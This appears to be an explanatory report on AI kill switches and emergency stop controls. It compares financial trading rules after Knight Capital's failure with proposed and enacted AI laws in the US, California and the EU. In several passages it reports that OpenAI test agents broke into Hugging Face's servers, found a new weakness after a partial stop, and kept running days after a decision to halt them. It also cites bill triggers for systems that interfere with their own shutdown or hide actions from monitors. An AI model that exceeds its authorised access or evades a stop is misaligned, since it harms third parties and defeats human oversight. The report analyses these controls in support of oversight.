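| Detection, until engineers began to investigate | 0 to 2 | 2 minutes |
| Diagnosis | 2 to 10 | 8 minutes |
| Decision to stop, and preparing the red button | 10 to 25 | 15 minutes |
| Spread of the stop command | 25 to 40 | 15 minutes |

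Google did not give a separate time for the decision. Engineers were already preparing the button by the tenth minute, so they must have decided quickly.

Three-quarters of the 40 minutes passed after the engineers knew the cause. A perfect diagnosis would have saved at most eight minutes, while a button ready to press would have saved about 15. The button turned off only one feature, so the engineers had to know that feature was at fault before they could choose the button.

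Recovery took longer than the stop, about two hours and 40 minutes in one large region, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. Google also took about an hour to post its first public notice, because the outage had taken down the system it used for such notices. An agent's alarms should therefore not depend on systems the agent could damage.

### False alarms and partial stops

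False alarms can be expensive. With the figures above, stopping at all 1,080 alarms would cost $108,000. This would prevent about $2.4 million of harm for the e-mail agent but only $32,000 for the coding agent.

False alarms also lead people to expect the next alarm to be false. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

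Operators can reduce these costs with a partial stop. Suppose the coding agent loses its permission to change files but can still read them and plan, and that this stop costs $20 instead of $100. If it prevents the same harm, the threshold falls from 25% to 5%, so an alarm with a 7% chance of being real justifies it. In July OpenAI described a monitor for agents on long tasks that similarly pauses a single session and asks the user to examine it. A false alarm costs less if the user can easily resume the work, but OpenAI's system for developers has no general way to resume a conversation it has stopped.

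But a partial stop can fall short, as OpenAI's did on 5 July. Staff took Artifactory offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about, then let the tests resume. The agents found another weakness the next day. Feldgoise and colleagues advise anyone ordering a shutdown to consider how they will verify that it worked. After a partial stop, that means watching the agent's effects on other systems and stopping everything if the harm continues.

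## What laws and regulators require of stop controls

During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI alone decided how and when to stop its agents. Stockbrokers have less freedom in such decisions, and lawmakers want to limit AI companies' freedom too. Stop controls include both kill switches and automatic limits that block further action. This section compares the rules for them on four points: whether a firm must have a stop control, whether it must test the control, whether it must deal with retired code and controls, and who may order a stop. The financial rules are in force and fairly detailed. Most of the American rules for AI are still proposals, and they concentrate on whether a firm must have a stop control and who may order a stop.

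### The rule that Knight broke

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and most of it took effect on 14 July 2011. It applies to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Before orders reach the market, a broker's controls must block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the firm or a customer. They must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

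These are automatic limits, and the rule does not require a separate kill switch. But it also gives firms a general duty to manage the risks of market access. The SEC interpreted that duty broadly, and in its order it treated Knight's lack of an emergency procedure as a breach.

Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule, partly because the rule had been in force for only about a year when Knight failed. The failure was also very public, and Knight lacked the blocking controls that the rule required.

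The rule makes firms review their controls at least once a year, but a firm can review a control without testing it. Knight's staff disagreed about whether some of the firm's review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. The chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive instead certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC accepted was a drafting error. Eight senior employees, all of whom believed that Knight was complying, had signed supporting statements with a similar error. Correct wording would not have blocked any of the orders in the failure five months later.

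The rule does not deal specifically with old code, but the SEC found that Knight had broken the rule's general duty by lacking controls to prevent the activation of "code no longer intended for use" that was still on its live servers. It also noted that Knight's periodic reviews had never considered whether the firm needed such controls. This finding comes close to a legal duty to deal with dormant switches, but it is part of a settlement that binds only Knight. Other firms can treat it as a warning but not as a detailed standard.

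The $12 million penalty was about 2.6% of what Knight had already lost. It also covered breaches of short selling rules, because SMARS had sold shares Knight did not own and had neither marked the orders correctly nor arranged to borrow the shares. The order's other requirements may have mattered more. Knight had to pay for an independent consultant to examine how it developed and installed software, whether its capital limits could block orders, and how it responded to emergencies. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC's approval, and the consultant had to check later how the firm was carrying out the changes.

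### Europe's "kill functionality"

European Union law has required a kill switch by name since January 2018. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, sets detailed rules for algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and markets. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or desk was responsible for each order.

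This function alone would not have saved Knight, because cancelling waiting orders does not reverse trades already made or prevent a router from sending new orders. Article 15 deals with that problem by requiring a limit on how many times a trading strategy can repeat itself. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system must switch off until a designated staff member turns it back on. A sensible limit would probably have stopped Power Peg very early. Article 16 requires monitoring alerts within five seconds of the event that causes them.

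RTS 6 also has stronger testing duties than the American rule. Once a year, a firm must test whether its trading systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy traffic. The tests must use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. They must not affect the live system, which is sensible but means they could miss a fault on one live machine, like the one on Knight's eighth server. A separate article requires a designated person to review any important change to the live system beforehand.

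Under RTS 6, compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach somebody who does. Like the American rule, RTS 6 does not specifically require firms to remove retired code.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most direct American proposal for AI is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

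The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text published by Lieu's office, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and made at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These include companies that build somebody else's model into their products, so a very large vendor of agents might be covered without having trained a model itself. An ordinary business that runs an agent on a rented model would not be covered.

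Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to issue rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from producing answers
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures for when there is a credible risk, such as slowing the model down, turning off one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. DHS could decide to require none of these. The bill also does not require companies to test the earlier version in advance, although reverting can make things worse, as it did at Knight.

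After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, DHS could determine that a "covered incident" had occurred and order a company to act. Unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage would count. So would some events that had not yet hurt anybody, such as a system interfering with its own shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitor. The broadest category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that might include minor errors, such as an agent tidying the wrong folder, though any order would have to be proportionate. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

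The bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the break-in began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a lawyer could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached another company's servers. But the phrase "other structured testing" has no such condition, so the exclusion could still apply.

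### A switch that nobody has to test

The bill would require companies to "maintain" a shutdown capability but would not require regular tests of it. After a company confirmed that it had carried out an order, DHS would have to verify this by an audit, an inspection or similar means. The first outside check of a company's kill switch might therefore happen during an emergency.

The bill's clause on minor violations weakens the incentive to test. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose a software update breaks a company's kill switch in January, and nobody notices until DHS orders a shutdown in November. If the company repairs the switch within 30 days, it has apparently complied with the law all year, so weekly testing would have given it no legal advantage. The clause would be more useful if it protected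 only companies that had recently tested the switch.

The bill also does not address retired controls. Suppose a company moves its model to new machines and builds a new kill switch for them, but leaves the old one on the operators' screen. The company has the capability the bill requires, but an operator who presses the old switch in an emergency will not stop the model.

DHS would have to issue its rules every year, so it would have regular chances to fill both gaps by adding a test and a duty to remove old switches. It would also have to publish, within 180 days, voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

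Three House members released an outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk management blog. It would give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, deals mainly with oversight and reporting. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill, as introduced, would have prevented states from adding certain duties of their own, but one of its sponsors said in a November summary that it would let states keep stronger protections.

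### California's order and the report that followed

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most powerful models to implement shutdown capabilities, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53, which California passed the following year, relies on companies to design their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence behind them.

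Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order that called for expert recommendations, as Ruskin (2026) reported in *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options*. The order did not require anyone to build a kill switch. Five days later, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers and listed a compulsory "emergency shutoff" among the proposals being considered.

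The resulting report, released on 18 November, recommends that companies develop "verified" protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state could use this power when a company refused to contain a system itself, and that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down.

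A demonstration is a kind of test, so on this point the report goes further than the federal bill. How much further depends on details such as how often the switch is demonstrated and who watches. One demonstration before release would not reveal a switch that broke six months later. A staff member at the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The report suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

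None of this is law yet. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants or banks decide who gets a loan. The person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, and this wording allows for a controlled stop.

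These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in the law's listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

Article 14 covers systems based on their use, whereas the American bill covers them based on their cost and revenue. A small company's hiring agent could need a stop button in Europe but would fall well below the American bill's thresholds. The American bill could cover a coding agent built on one of the world's most expensive models even if Article 14 did not. The AI Act requires companies to test high-risk systems before selling them, but it sets no schedule for testing the stop button.

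| Rule | Must a stop control exist? | Must the firm test it? | Retired code or controls | Who may order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Market Access Rule** (in force) | Yes, automatic limits on orders | Yearly review and certificate | No specific duty, but the SEC penalised Knight over old code | The firm |
| **RTS 6** (in force) | Yes, a kill function and automatic limits | Yes, yearly, under heavy traffic | No specific duty | The firm, whose compliance staff must have access or a contact who does |
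| **AI Kill Switch Act** (proposed) | Yes | Not in the bill, though later rules could require it | Nothing | The company or DHS |
| **California's report** (recommendations) | Yes | Yes, by demonstration | Nothing in the published summaries | The company, or the state if it refuses |
| **AI Act, Article 14** (passed, not yet applicable) | Yes, for high-risk uses | General testing before sale | No specific duty | The person overseeing the system |

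### Should kill switches be compulsory?

Supporters of a legal requirement can point out that the company running an AI system does not bear all the harm the system causes. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Lieu called the bill "urgent, common sense legislation" for models that escape their guardrails (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

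One alternative is to make companies pay for the damage and let them choose their own safeguards. California's attorney general is trying something like this, and in November he sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for its agents' attacks. But Knight had hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money at risk and still put no automatic stop on SMARS, so the threat of a lawsuit may not persuade every AI company to build one.

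A company can have the power to stop an AI model without being able to do it quickly and completely. In July, OpenAI staff found a version of the model still running ten days after the company first decided to stop it. Opponents could say that a law would add paperwork but little safety, because AI companies can already turn off the models they run. OpenAI's experience suggests otherwise. It is a stronger argument for requiring companies to practise shutdowns than for only requiring them to have a switch.

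The strongest objection is that a shutdown would hurt people who depend on the model. Suppose 10,000 businesses use it and each loses $500 an hour when it is off. A one-day shutdown would cost them $120 million, which is more than the $100 million of damage that counts as an incident under the American bill. A mistaken shutdown could last a week unless DHS or a court acted sooner, because a company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order and DHS would have five days to answer. A shutdown could also harm patients if a hospital used the model to help set priorities in its emergency department.

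The bill only partly addresses this. DHS would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and a company that received an order would have to notify its users as far as practicable. When officials know where the fault is, suspending one account or capability would be much less disruptive than a full shutdown.

A government order may also come too late. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July. If the bill had been in force and had covered the break-in, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report it. California's report would shorten the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would have moved the date to 22 July, still more than a week after the break-in. In most accidents the company will have to stop the system itself, and the government's power will matter mainly when a company refuses or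 gives up too early.

Officials could use this power to put pressure on a company they disliked. The American bill has some protection against this, including a report to Congress and review by a federal appeals court. Clear triggers would help too. Bureau of AI argues that terms such as "emergency" leave officials to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. The bill's thresholds for deaths and damage are clearer than such terms, but its definition of loss of control is not.

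A compulsory switch also cannot reach every copy of a model. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download can turn off its own service but not the copies on other people's machines. A switch would still be useful for the many agents that depend on a company's servers.

A duty to build and test a kill switch is therefore easier to justify than a government power to use it. A company can run tests at quiet times on a small part of the system, and they also make its own emergency stops more reliable. The power to order a shutdown can do much more damage if officials misjudge the situation, so it needs narrower triggers and a quick appeal.

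Businesses that depend on a model can reduce that damage themselves. Bureau of AI advises them to work out what would happen to their operations if an order shut down their provider's model. A hospital could disconnect from the model for an hour on a quiet afternoon, with extra staff present, and see which jobs people can do without it.
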